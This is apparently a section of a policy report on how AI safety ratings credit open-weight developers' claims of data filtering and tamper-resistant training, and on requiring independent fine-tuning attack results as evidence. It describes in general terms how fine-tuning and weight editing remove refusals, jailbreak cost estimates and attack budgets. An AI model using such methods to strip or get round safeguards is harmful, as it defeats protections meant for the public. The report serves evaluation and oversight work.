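Published ratings rarely cover data filtering, and they base their tamper-resistance scores on what developers write. No rating described below includes a test of whether an open-weight model's safeguards survive fine-tuning.

### One indicator in the AI Safety Index

In the Summer 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, the indicator "Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning" measures whether a company keeps a model's original safety measures in place when someone fine-tunes it. The Index distinguishes fine-tuning on the company's own platform, where the company's core filters stay active, from releasing the full weights, which potentially lets users disable every protection "unless tamper-resistant controls are in place".

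The institute places this indicator under Current Harms, a domain for "demonstrated safety outcomes rather than commitments or processes". Four of the domain's nine indicators are benchmark results, but the entries for this one contain no test results. They list the weights each company has released, the fine-tuning services it offers and, for some open models, the verdict "No tamper-resistant safeguards".

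Nobody outside the panel can tell how much such a verdict affects a company's grade, because reviewers gave each company one letter grade for the whole domain and the institute set no fixed weights for the indicators. If a reviewer weighted the domain's nine indicators equally, this one would make up 1/54 of the overall grade, since there are six domains. Moving from the bottom to the top of the scale on this indicator would then add 0.08 to an overall score that runs from 0 to 4.3. That could reverse the order of Z.ai (0.88) and Alibaba Cloud (0.87), but no other neighbours in the ranking are that close.

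The Summer 2026 sheet gives the negative verdict to Meta's Llama, xAI's Grok 1, Alibaba's open Qwen models, and the DeepSeek, GLM and Mistral models. It gives no verdict for OpenAI's gpt-oss or Google's Gemma, although neither company claims tamper-resistant training for them. OpenAI's entry mentions its open safeguard models, which support custom safety policies, but these are add-on filters.

Earlier editions treated the same models differently. The entry in the first, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), listed public weights and fine-tuning services but gave no verdict on tamper resistance. The institute gave Gemma 3 the negative verdict in Summer 2025, then gave it to both Gemma 3 and gpt-oss in Winter 2025. Six months later both verdicts had disappeared, and the entry does not explain why. Gemma 4 had come out in the meantime, but nothing in Google's documents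 for it would justify the change.

Meta's entry changed for a clearer reason. In Winter 2025 its frontier model was Llama 4 Maverick, which had public weights and no tamper-resistant safeguards. By Summer 2026 it was Muse Spark, whose weights Meta kept private, and the entry read "Frontier model weights protected". Keeping those weights private does not protect the Llama weights that people had already downloaded.

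The sheet cites weak sources for its negative verdicts. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, the links appear to lead to Hugging Face pages for DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3, although the sheet names newer models. The Winter 2025 sheet has the same three links. The link for Mistral is a Google search for "mistral large 3". None of the links leads to an attack study. A developer may use a safeguard without mentioning it on a download page, so the missing mentions don't establish that the safeguards are missing. The verdicts are still probably right, since no major developer is known to claim tamper-resistant training.

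The index therefore comes close to crediting stated practice. If Z.ai stated on its model page that it had trained GLM to resist tampering, the Future of Life Institute would have no test result to dispute the claim with, and its policy is to assume that official reports are truthful. The institute also concedes that it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose.

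If a company publishes nothing about fine-tuning or weight release for its frontier models, the institute also assumes, in the company's favour, that the public has no access to either. This is sensible for weights, because people would notice if the weights were available to download. Nobody would notice an unannounced safeguard in the same way, so silence is much weaker evidence that a developer has none.

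None of the index's 37 indicators is devoted to data filtering, but in the 2024 edition the Future of Life Institute noted that Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, removes potentially harmful data from its training set. The note is based on the company's survey response and appears in brackets in an entry on external testing. It doesn't specify the topics, the amount removed or the method. When Casper and colleagues later read the documentation for Z.ai's GLM-4.5, they found no mention of curating data for safety. Z.ai may have stopped filtering by then, or it may have continued without writing about it.

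### Ratings of disclosure and of plans

A developer has a better chance of earning points for a filtering claim in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their models and practices. Three of the indicators cover the methods, purpose and techniques of data processing. Because the index measures transparency, a detailed account of a biology filter could earn points whether or not the filter worked.

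However, the index covers only one flagship model per company. Wan and colleagues scored OpenAI on o3 and Google on Gemini 2.5, both closed models, so the companies' statements about filtering gpt-oss or Gemma could not count. Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek were scored on open-weight models. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the results, reports that open-weight developers scored higher on average than closed ones, but that these three were in the bottom half. It also describes companies as still opaque about training data.

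A claim of tamper-resistant training would not fit as well. It could have counted as a disclosure under the 2023 and 2024 editions' indicators on how developers mitigate risks. The disclosure would have been just as transparent even if an attack later defeated the safeguard.

SaferAI, a non-profit, rates companies' risk management by scoring their published safety frameworks, which set out how they will handle severe risks. The Future of Life Institute reprinted SaferAI's 66 criteria and its scores as of June 2025. None of the criteria is specifically about data filtering or tamper resistance, and the assessment excludes model cards, where most filtering claims appear. DeepSeek and Zhipu had no framework to assess. In its Summer 2026 index, the Institute still found none from either company, and none from Alibaba or Mistral.

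A developer that put its safeguard in a framework could earn credit under "deployment measures", which made up about 4.4 percent of SaferAI's total score. Of that credit, 60 percent depended on how precisely the company defined its measures and 40 percent on proof that they were sufficient. SaferAI then used the higher of this combined score and a separate score for third-party verification. For example, xAI received its verification score of 50 percent instead of its combined score of 35 percent. Companies could therefore earn points with or without outside evidence.

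AI Lab Watch, a site by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman, assessed how leading companies work to avert catastrophic risks. It was last updated on 15 September 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, so it does not cover later claims, including those for Gemma 4 and Beam. The institute still uses the site's record of companies' published safety research in its own index. A company that published a paper on tamper resistance might therefore earn credit for research, even if it never used the method in a released model.

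| Rating | Points for a filtering claim? | Points for a tamper-resistance claim? | What earns the points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Summer 2026 | No dedicated indicator | Probably, at reviewers' discretion | Stated practice |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, December 2025 | Yes, if detailed and about the flagship model | Possibly, as a disclosed mitigation | Disclosure |
| SaferAI, June 2025 | Only if it appears in a safety framework | Only if it appears in a safety framework | Plans and stated practice, with some credit for proof and outside checks |
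| AI Lab Watch | No new claims assessed since September 2025 | No new claims assessed since September 2025 | No current score |

### Reasons to credit what developers say

Rewarding disclosure can lead companies to publish information they would otherwise keep private. In the 2024 transparency index, companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and the mean score rose from 37 to 58. If filtering claims earned points, more developers might explain what they removed and how, and researchers could then examine those explanations.

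That incentive may not last. In 2025 the share of companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 to 30 percent, and the mean score fell to about 41. Part of the drop is probably due to a harder test, since Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. But some companies also withheld information they had previously published. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

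Giving credit for stated practices also works for developers and raters that cannot afford a lab to test attacks. AI21 Labs, a much smaller company than Alibaba, scored 66 on the 2025 index, compared with Alibaba's 26. Preparing a report still takes staff time, and one company declined to take part because its team was too busy. But describing an existing filter costs far less than training a second model to measure its effect.

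Scorers can also apply such a rule consistently. Two members of the transparency index's team independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed in 89.4 percent of 1,300 cases. This is good evidence that they read the disclosures the same way, but it doesn't show whether the disclosures were true.

### When words cost nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send, doesn't bind the sender and can't be verified by the recipient. Such messages can still be useful when both sides want the same outcome, as when two drivers tell each other which way they will turn. But a rater and a developer often want different things, since the rater wants to know which safeguards exist and the developer wants a good grade.

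Suppose a developer called Alder spends $500,000 on a biology filter, while its competitor Birch spends nothing. A rater gives a point to any developer that says it filtered its data, and the point brings in $1 million of extra business. Birch can falsely claim to have filtered its data and gain the full $1 million, so Alder has a financial reason to drop its filter before the next model. If only true claims earned the point, Alder would come out $500,000 ahead and Birch would have a reason to build a filter.

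The rater learns nothing from either sentence. If 40 of 100 developers filter their data and all 100 say they do, each claim has only a 40 percent chance of being true. If something deters 50 of the 60 developers that don't filter from lying, only 50 developers make the claim, 40 of them truthfully, and the chance rises to 80 percent. Claims become informative when developers that don't filter find them harder to make.

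Few developers are likely to be as cynical as Birch. Their engineers know what they did and could reveal it after changing jobs, and a public lie could harm a company more than a good rating would help it. Still, the Future of Life Institute compared the public messaging of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI with their commercial conduct and positions on legislation, and concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". That finding weakens the case for taking these companies' descriptions of themselves on trust, though it isn't about data filtering.

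Honest mistakes may be a bigger problem than lies. Anthropic's researchers trained an unfiltered model for comparison, and without it they would not have noticed that one of their filters had failed. Under a rule that credits stated practice, a developer that skipped the comparison would earn the same point and never find out that its filter had failed.

The rule also puts developers at a disadvantage if they do good work without disclosing it. A third company, Cedar, might filter its data thoroughly but keep the details private because it fears copyright claims or doesn't want to help anyone find the removed documents. Cedar would then score lower than Birch, even though Birch only wrote a sentence and did no filtering.

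Results from the transparency index suggest that communication alone can raise a score substantially. After Wan and colleagues sent companies their initial scores, the companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points, and AI21 Labs gained 19. The companies are unlikely to have changed so many practices in a few weeks, so most of the increase must have come from better explanations. That is a success for a transparency index, but if the same points measured safety, models would appear to have become safer because their developers had explained more.

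Raters can also miss a disclosure and conclude that the developer made none. For six companies that didn't submit reports, the team searched public documents by hand and also ran an AI agent. On average, the agent found information that the people had missed for 13 indicators per company. It added at most one item per company across all the indicators on data, computing power and other resources used to build the model, so few of the gaps concerned training data. A rater will therefore usually find any filtering claim in a model card.

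### Can the law make false claims costly?

Legal penalties could discourage a company like Birch from lying, but the main new AI laws cover these claims only partly. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their frontier models, or about how they manage it. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The fines, of up to $1 million per violation, apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

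The law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Many open-weight models use far less. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters used per token times the number of training tokens. Llama 4 Scout uses 17 billion parameters per token and was trained on 40 trillion tokens, which gives about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, or 4 percent of the threshold. Meta may be a frontier developer because of other models, but a false statement about filtering Scout's data would probably fall outside this provision.

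Where the law applies, the fine may be too small to deter false claims. If a false claim is worth $1 million to a developer and has a 5 percent chance of leading to the maximum fine of $1 million for one violation, the expected fine is $50,000. The law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, which could raise the chance of discovery. Because of its good-faith exemption, an honest developer with a useless filter faces little risk of a fine.

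The European Union's AI Act applies to more of these developers. It requires anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of the content used to train it, and it does not exempt open-weight models or companies based outside the EU. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models released before August 2025. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

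But the summary does not have to mention a filter for dangerous science, and Google's summary for Gemma 4 did not. The duty therefore does more to expose false descriptions of data sources than false claims about such filters.

General laws against deceptive marketing also cover statements about AI models of any size. A regulator using these laws would have to show that a claim was misleading, which would be difficult with a phrase such as "filtered for quality and safety" because almost any filter would make it true.

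### Crediting only claims that could be proved wrong

A rater could keep some of the benefits of crediting statements by giving credit only to those specific enough for evidence to contradict. The table below uses an invented developer to show what a filtering claim would need to contain.

| What the claim must state | Example | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model and training stages | The filter covered all pretraining and fine-tuning data for version 2.0 | Records of unfiltered data at any stage |
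| Material removed | Papers in English and Chinese on making viruses more transmissible | Many such papers in a sample of the remaining data |
| Amount removed | 3 percent of all documents | Filter logs with a different total |
| Filter's errors | It caught 95 percent of the hazardous documents in a random sample of 20,000 | A much lower figure when other specialists label the sample |
| Effect at release | The model scores 35 percent on a named test, and an unfiltered model of the same design scores 45 | A different score when someone runs the test |
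| Durability | The score stays below 40 percent after fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biology papers, in the best of five attacks | A higher score within the same attack budget |
| Evidence kept | An auditor can inspect the code, logs and samples of removed text | The developer cannot produce them |

A claim about tamper-resistant training would need the same details about the model, its behaviour at release and its durability. It should also include how much ordinary ability the model lost, because the few defences that have held up in published tests were in badly weakened models.

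Wan and colleagues made a similar change to the transparency index in 2025. Earlier editions gave a point for any clear description of a model's capabilities, even an incomplete one. A company now has to list the capabilities it optimised for after pretraining. The team also counts an evaluation as reproducible by outsiders only if its code and prompts are published.

Few existing claims about open-weight models would earn full credit. OpenAI named biosecurity as a target of its filtering for gpt-oss and reported its fine-tuning tests in detail, but it didn't publish how much data it removed in total or the filter's error rates, so it might earn partial credit. Neither Google's statement about Gemma 4 nor Reflection's introductory phrase about "harmful content" would earn any.

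A rater would have to give credit for reporting these figures, however good or bad they look. Otherwise a developer that honestly reported catching 80 percent of hazardous documents would score lower than one that invented a figure of 99 percent. The transparency index also offers a precedent here, since a company can earn a point by admitting that it lacks certain information, such as the energy used by a rented data centre, if it names the party that has it.

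Developers can easily make specific claims if nobody will check them, and outsiders cannot check most of the rows in the table. They can rerun a test on the released model or attack its weights, but only an employee, an auditor or a court could compare the stated amount of removed text with the logs. Requiring detail therefore helps outsiders check claims about durability more than claims about filtering. It does make lying more work, since Birch would have to invent consistent figures and hope that no former employee contradicted them.

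How much credit such a claim deserves depends on what the score is meant to measure. A transparency index can reasonably give full marks for a specific and complete account of a filter. A safety rating should give the same account little credit until there is evidence that the filter worked, especially in a domain reserved for demonstrated outcomes. It should give no credit for a bare statement that the developer filtered its data.

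## Should credit wait for independent attack results?

Under the second scoring rule, a rater gives no points for a safeguard until people outside the developer's control have attacked it and reported the outcome. These attackers must have chosen their own methods and been free to publish a bad result without the developer's permission. If a low-budget attack broke the safeguard, the developer earns nothing. If the safeguard withstood a serious attack, the developer earns credit for protection up to the budget the attackers used.

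An attack can't establish that a developer filtered its data, so under this rule a filtering claim can earn points only for the results of filtering, which are that the model lacks certain knowledge and that outsiders could not easily teach it that knowledge.

### The case for waiting

If an inflated score helps to justify releasing a model's weights, nobody can undo the release. *Beyond the Binary* argues that developers should therefore open advanced models only when there is credible evidence that they can manage the risks. It also warns that outsiders currently can't verify whether companies' safety frameworks work.

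This argument is strongest for tests run before release. Once the weights are public, withholding credit can't contain that model, but it can still affect which models businesses adopt and whether the developer relies on the same safeguard again.

Outside attackers have broken almost every tamper-resistance method they have tested, including methods whose inventors had reported good results. This is a more direct reason to wait, because a developer's own successful test has been a poor predictor of whether a method survives outside attack.

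### A framework from a rated developer

Z.ai, one of the companies in the AI Safety Index, has accepted part of this argument. In November 2026, it and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, published the risk management framework by Tse and colleagues. Three of the eight listed contributors are from Z.ai. The framework calls worst-case testing under adversarial fine-tuning "a necessary step for open-weight release". It also recommends that auditors have full access to a model's weights and internal states, and that developers consider other ways of altering a model, such as pruning it or merging it with another.

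However, the framework rarely requires outsiders to do the testing. It reserves third-party audits for releases that surpass the best closed models. It calls for standard evaluation protocols for releases that match those models, and only simplified evaluation and self-governance for releases well below them.

Few open-weight models would currently need an outside audit under these terms. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. Still, CAISI rated its overall capabilities as similar to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro, another leading open-weight model, about eight months behind the frontier.

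Z.ai benefits from a threshold that its models don't reach. The threshold is still a defensible rule for deciding whether to release a model, since a weaker model adds less to what people can already do. But a rater is deciding whether a safeguard deserves points, and can withhold them without suggesting that the developer should have kept the model private.

Z.ai's use of outside testing seems to be changing. It told the Future of Life Institute that it had commissioned no independent testing before releasing the model covered by the institute's survey. Tse and colleagues say that vetted security partners evaluated GLM-5.3 before Z.ai published the weights, but they don't say whether the partners tried fine-tuning it.

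### What an attack report should contain

The testers should try several kinds of attack. In the tests by Hossain and colleagues, the most effective of the nine attacks produced the highest harmfulness score for only 14 of the 21 models. A tester who used only that attack would have missed the worst result for the other seven.

The testers should also search for effective attack settings, then repeat the most promising attacks, since a safeguard can survive a few runs by luck. Even 30 failed runs in a row would not rule out a 10 percent chance of success per run.

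A report needs to state the attack budget, including data, computing power, number of settings tried and staff time, in enough detail for readers to judge who could carry out the attack. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and well-resourced groups comparable to an AI developer. A tester could say which of these attackers the budget matches.

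Refusals and dangerous knowledge need separate measurements. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) describes free software from the non-profit FAR.AI that measures both. The software removes a model's refusals, by fine-tuning or by editing its weights, and tests the model before and after. To measure compliance, it uses 1,111 open-ended questions about biological, chemical and cyber attacks. To measure knowledge, it uses the multiple-choice WMDP test, whose questions are mostly harmless enough that models rarely refuse them.

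The researchers multiply the two results to estimate what they call effective dangerous capability. If c is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers and a is its accuracy on the knowledge test, the safety gap is:

(c × a after the attack) − (c × a before the attack)

For example, if a model's accuracy stays at 85 percent while its compliance rises from 5 to 95 percent, the gap is about 0.77. These figures are close to the extremes that Dombrowski and colleagues found. Most of the original Llama-3 models complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous requests, and the altered versions complied with up to 95 percent. Biology accuracy ranged from about 55 percent in the smallest model to 85 percent in the largest, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it, so the gap grew with model size.

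A rater should see both measurements as well as their product. A model that answers 95 percent of requests but scores 30 percent on the knowledge test gets a product of about 0.29, and so does a model that answers 36 percent and scores 80 percent. The first scores little better than someone guessing among four options, whereas the second scores well but often refuses to answer. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that the product is a proxy and may overstate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones.

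Combined scores can also hide a partial success. Hossain and colleagues found that the model protected with TAR, which simulates attacks during training, still refused 38 percent of harmful requests on average after malicious attacks, compared with 10 percent for the unprotected model. Small models, however, can look more resistant than they are because they give vague and unconvincing answers even after they stop refusing.

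The report must also show how much the attack reduced the model's ordinary abilities. When Hossain and colleagues looked only for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B, one attack cut its score on a general knowledge test from 59 to 18 percent. One test of ordinary ability may not be enough, since Dombrowski and colleagues found that fine-tuning noticeably worsened answers to harmless questions but barely changed multiple-choice scores.

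The toolkit's harmful fine-tuning set contains 51 examples, which can teach a model to comply but cannot teach it much of the virology that was filtered out. To test a filtering claim, the attackers would also have to train the model on the missing subject, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their collection of biology papers.

### How much does a pass prove?

Withstanding an attack at one budget is little evidence that a defence will withstand a larger one. Hossain and colleagues found that the defences that helped against their deliberately weakened attack failed against the full-strength version. A rater who saw only the weaker test would have credited safeguards that a more determined attacker could remove.

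The result of a larger attack is hard to predict because a model may not recover hazardous capabilities gradually. Suppose two models both score 30 percent on a hazardous biology test after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. After 10,000 steps, one might still score 30 percent and the other 60. Scores at several points are more useful than the final score alone, since a rising score suggests that the safeguard was already weakening when the test stopped.

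The budget should also reflect what attacks cost. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that 10,000 steps of fine-tuning cost about $50, so 100,000 steps would cost about $500. A safeguard that withstands $50 of fine-tuning but not $500 would barely hinder a serious attacker.

Raters could report attack results the way FAR.AI does. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) that works on more than three quarters of harmful requests in a field. The cost was $58 for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000, though it warns that this is "not a certificate of safety". The leaderboard covers only four closed models and prompt-based attacks, but a rater could likewise report that an open-weight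 safeguard resisted attacks costing up to a stated amount.

### Who does this work, and who pays?

Academic researchers and non-profits have done most of the published tampering tests, often with donated resources. Hossain and colleagues used computers provided by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. Their search involved 360 trials per model. Assuming each trial took an hour on a machine that rents for $25 an hour, the computing would cost $9,000 per model, excluding staff time.

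Larger models are harder to test. The Safety Gap Toolkit can alter models of up to about 300 billion parameters on one machine with eight high-end H100 processors. It could not alter the 405-billion-parameter Llama model, so Dombrowski and colleagues wrote separate code for a compressed version. Casper and colleagues say that testing thousands of models would require shared infrastructure that does not yet exist.

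Governments have the money to test larger models, but their published tests of Chinese models seldom address tampering. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 was potentially more robust against jailbreaks than other Chinese open-weight models it had evaluated. That result covers only prompts, and CAISI cautions that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards however well it does on such tests. CAISI's preliminary evaluation of Kimi K3 used a small set of benchmarks, including one on building working cyberattacks. Neither evaluation would count as an independent attack result for a claim of tamper resistance.

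FAR.AI has also independently tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its *Security Stress Test* reports that one attack took about 150 minutes of a person's time, and that a publicly known jailbreak for the previous version still worked unchanged. These attacks also went through the model's inputs, so they expose weaknesses in its refusals but do not measure how well any safeguard survives fine-tuning.

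An evaluator can be independent of a developer and still have an interest in the result. CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, called reliance on foreign AI like DeepSeek "dangerous and shortsighted", according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. CAISI's measurements may be sound, and other researchers can repeat them because the weights are open. A rater should still look for confirmation from someone without a stake in the competition between American and Chinese companies.

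Researchers can also have ties to the defences they test. Samuel Simko led the work on the CRL defence and also worked on *TamperBench*, so its test of CRL was not fully independent.

### What companies say about their evaluators

The Future of Life Institute now asks companies in its survey whether they commissioned independent organisations to test their most capable model before release. It defines independent as having no financial or governance ties to the company. Follow-up questions cover each evaluator's ties, its access to the model, and who controls publication.

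OpenAI said that CAISI, the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluator METR have no financial ties to it. It said only that Apollo Research, SecureBio and Irregular have no governance ties to it. OpenAI gives all its evaluators free use of its models as needed, and does not consider this a financial incentive. Google DeepMind pays its evaluators, and told the institute that it checks their independence and that payment never depends on their conclusions.

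A testing company that hopes for repeat business has a reason to avoid embarrassing its client. Paid tests can still be useful, and skilled testers need to earn a living when few public bodies fund this work. Readers should also know about past contracts. For example, FAR.AI searched for jailbreaks in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before its release and later ranked GPT-5.6 Sol as one of the two strongest models on its leaderboard. There is no sign that the earlier work influenced the ranking.

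Control over publication may matter more than payment. Evaluators need OpenAI's approval to publish pre-release results, and OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its own documents. METR published after such a review and said the changes had not affected its conclusions. Google DeepMind publishes its own summaries of evaluators' findings. Good results are weaker evidence when the developer can hold back bad ones.

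The survey answers also suggest that evaluators had too little access to test tamper resistance. No company reported letting evaluators fine-tune the model or change its weights directly, though the survey offered that answer. OpenAI and Meta reported, at most, giving access to a version without refusal training or filters, and Google DeepMind reported only turning off filters. These answers concern closed models, but an open-weight developer that arranged testing before release on the same terms would get no evidence about durability.

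### Uneven and late testing

Requiring independent attack results before giving credit favours the models that researchers choose to test. Dombrowski and colleagues studied only the Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 families, and Hossain and colleagues studied only Llama, Qwen and Mistral models. Both teams chose families that come in many sizes, which makes comparison easier. A small developer with an unfamiliar model may wait years for a similar test, even if its safeguard is excellent.

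Popular models are also at a disadvantage because more teams attack them. If each team independently has a 20 percent chance of breaking a safeguard, a single team will probably fail, but there is an 89 percent chance that at least one of ten teams will succeed. A widely used model could then lose its points while an equally weak one attacked by only one team kept them.

Popularity is one reason to scrutinize a model more closely, since more people depend on it, but an obscure model can be just as dangerous if it is capable enough. CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking even though its downloads a month after release were less than 5 percent of gpt-oss's at the same stage. A rater could similarly choose models by capability and give each the same attack budget.

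Testing also takes time. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July 2026, 22 days after the model's release, and it did not have to run a long search for the best fine-tuning attack. The Future of Life Institute had stopped collecting evidence for its summer index on 3 June, before the model came out. Academic tests take longer. TAR came out in August 2024, and Qi and colleagues published their attacks on it that December. By comparison, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2.

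Late results are still useful because people can keep using the old weights indefinitely. A rater can update a score between editions, or ask developers to give testers the weights before release. But each result should apply only to the version tested. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting after any material change to the training data, the later stages of training or the model's design.

The rule's most serious weakness is that a working safeguard that no outsider has attacked gets the same score as one that failed within minutes. No major open-weight developer would currently earn a point. OpenAI, which fine-tuned gpt-oss and published detailed results, would receive the same zero as a developer that had tested nothing. A zero may be reasonable if points stand for proven protection, but readers could easily mistake it for evidence that the safeguard is bad.

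### Can publishing attacks help misuse?

A detailed attack report could show someone how to remove a safeguard. In software security, researchers often tell the company about a flaw and give it time to issue a fix before they publish. In September 2025, the UK AI Security Institute explored how far this approach could work for AI safeguards. This kind of disclosure helps less with open-weight models, because a developer can fix the next version but not copies people have already downloaded.

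Raters need to know what kinds of attack the testers used, the budget and the results, but not the full instructions. A few trusted reviewers can check the rest in private. FAR.AI held back some of its attacks from the leaderboard, and Dombrowski and colleagues released their dangerous questions without answers. Secrecy makes a result harder to reproduce, so a second team should repeat the most important tests under the same confidentiality rules.

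Publishing attack results often adds little danger, because most successful attacks on tamper-resistant training have used ordinary fine-tuning, which is already widely known. Testers should be more careful about publishing a new shortcut or a collection of texts that teaches a model hazardous biology.

### A common test

A rater could avoid much of this unevenness by commissioning the same test for every open-weight developer it scores. It would choose and pay the testers itself, give each model the same attacks and budget, and publish every result. Developers could correct factual errors but not block publication. The rater should keep some attacks secret until the test is over so that nobody can train a model specifically to resist them.

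The test could cost much less than a full search on every model. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, recommend starting with cheap, simple evaluations and using more demanding ones only where necessary. Their proposal concerns tests of dangerous abilities, where a model that fails an easy task probably can't do a hard one. For safeguards, testing can stop when a cheap attack succeeds. If a $50 attack is tried on each of ten models and breaks nine, and the tenth needs the full $9,000 search, the computing would cost $9,500, compared with $90,000 for ten full searches.

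The testers would also need to check whether each model has much dangerous knowledge to protect, since a weak model can pass without any safeguard. Mougan and colleagues say regulators should weigh the burden of an evaluation against the size of the company. If the rater pays, a small developer mainly has to spend time answering questions about its model.

Until every model has been tested, the rater should report "untested" as a separate outcome from "held up to this budget" and "broken at this budget". It also has to decide how an untested safeguard affects the overall grade. Suppose a developer averages 60 points out of 100 on nine other indicators. Counting the untested safeguard as zero lowers the developer's average to 54, the same grade it would get if an attack had broken the safeguard. Leaving the indicator out keeps the average at 60, which ranks the developer above an otherwise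 identical one whose safeguard failed. Both grades are unfair when only some developers have been tested. The rater could leave tamper resistance out of everyone's overall grade until it has tested them all, and publish the individual results separately in the meantime.

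## How could credit be scaled to the strength of the evidence?

Under the third scoring rule, the evidence discount, a rater starts from a safeguard's full value and gives the developer less credit when the evidence is weaker. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's SB 53 relies on AI companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies have the power to verify what the companies say. Unlike the law, a rater has to put a number on claims that nobody has verified yet, because it has to publish a grade in the meantime.

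### From a bare statement to an inspected pipeline

The table lists six kinds of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Evidence | What the rater has | Main doubts that remain |
|---|---|---|
| Bare statement | A sentence saying that the developer used the safeguard | Whether it did, and what exactly it did |
| Specific method | Topics, amounts removed, error rates or training steps | Whether the description is true and the method had any effect |
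| Developer-run test | The developer's own scores before and after an attack | Whether it chose an easy test or left out bad results |
| Outside review of that test | Comments from experts who saw the design and data | Whether a stronger attack would have succeeded |
| Independent attack survived | A result from outsiders at a stated budget | Whether a larger attack would succeed, and what caused the resistance |
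| Confirmed access to data and pipeline | An auditor's inspection of the training data, code and logs | Whether the files are the real ones, and how long the safeguard lasts |

Google's claim that it filtered Gemma 4's data for "quality and safety" is a bare statement. OpenAI's fine-tuning study of gpt-oss, which three outside reviewers commented on, is a reviewed developer test. No major open-weight developer's claimed safeguard has yet survived an independent fine-tuning attack.

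The order is approximate, because an audit of the data doesn't measure durability and a failed attack doesn't prove that the data was filtered. A rater should therefore judge practice, effect and durability separately instead of giving each developer a single place on the ladder.

### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of leading AI companies. The levels express how confident the auditors are, and higher levels require more time and more access to private information.

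| Level | Typical length | Evidence about training data | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The company's own statements about training | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Parts of the data and samples of training logs | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | The training data and cryptographic records of training | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
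| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | The data, hardware attestation and surprise inspections | Evasion techniques that nobody foresaw |

An AAL-1 audit would add little to a filtering claim, since auditors at this level accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. At AAL-2, an auditor could read a sample of the data and notice a careless filter, but could easily miss an unfiltered dataset outside the sample. An auditor would expect to catch most concealment only at AAL-3. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

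Auditors would get full access to a closed model's weights only at AAL-3. For an open-weight model they have that access from the start, so a short, fairly cheap audit could produce good evidence about durability but poor evidence about filtering.

A rater can't simply convert these levels into points, because they measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, whatever that conclusion is. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor could in principle become highly confident that a company's safeguards are very poor.

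Auditors of company reports make a similar distinction between limited and reasonable assurance. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board describes reasonable assurance as high but not absolute confidence that a report contains no material misstatement (*ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Frequently Asked Questions*, 2025). The auditor expresses it as an opinion. For limited assurance, the auditor checks less extensively and usually concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest a misstatement. Likewise, "We found no sign that the developer skipped the filter" deserves less credit than "in our opinion, the developer filtered its data", though a hurried reader could confuse the two.

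### Evidence grading in medicine

Medical reviewers often use a system called GRADE to rate their certainty about a treatment's effect as high, moderate, low or very low. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that evidence from randomised trials starts as high. Observational studies start as low, because patients who received a treatment may differ from those who didn't in ways that statistical adjustment cannot fully correct. BMJ Best Practice gives five reasons for then lowering the rating by one or two levels: biased study methods, imprecise results, inconsistent results, indirect evidence and selective publication. Reviewers can also raise the rating if a well-conducted observational study finds a large effect.

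A high rating means that the reviewers are very confident that the true effect lies close to the estimate, according to the definition reproduced in *Assessing causality in epidemiology*. The ratings also affect recommendations for doctors. According to HIFA's summary of the *BMJ* series on GRADE, high or moderate certainty typically supports a strong recommendation, while lower certainty leads to a conditional one.

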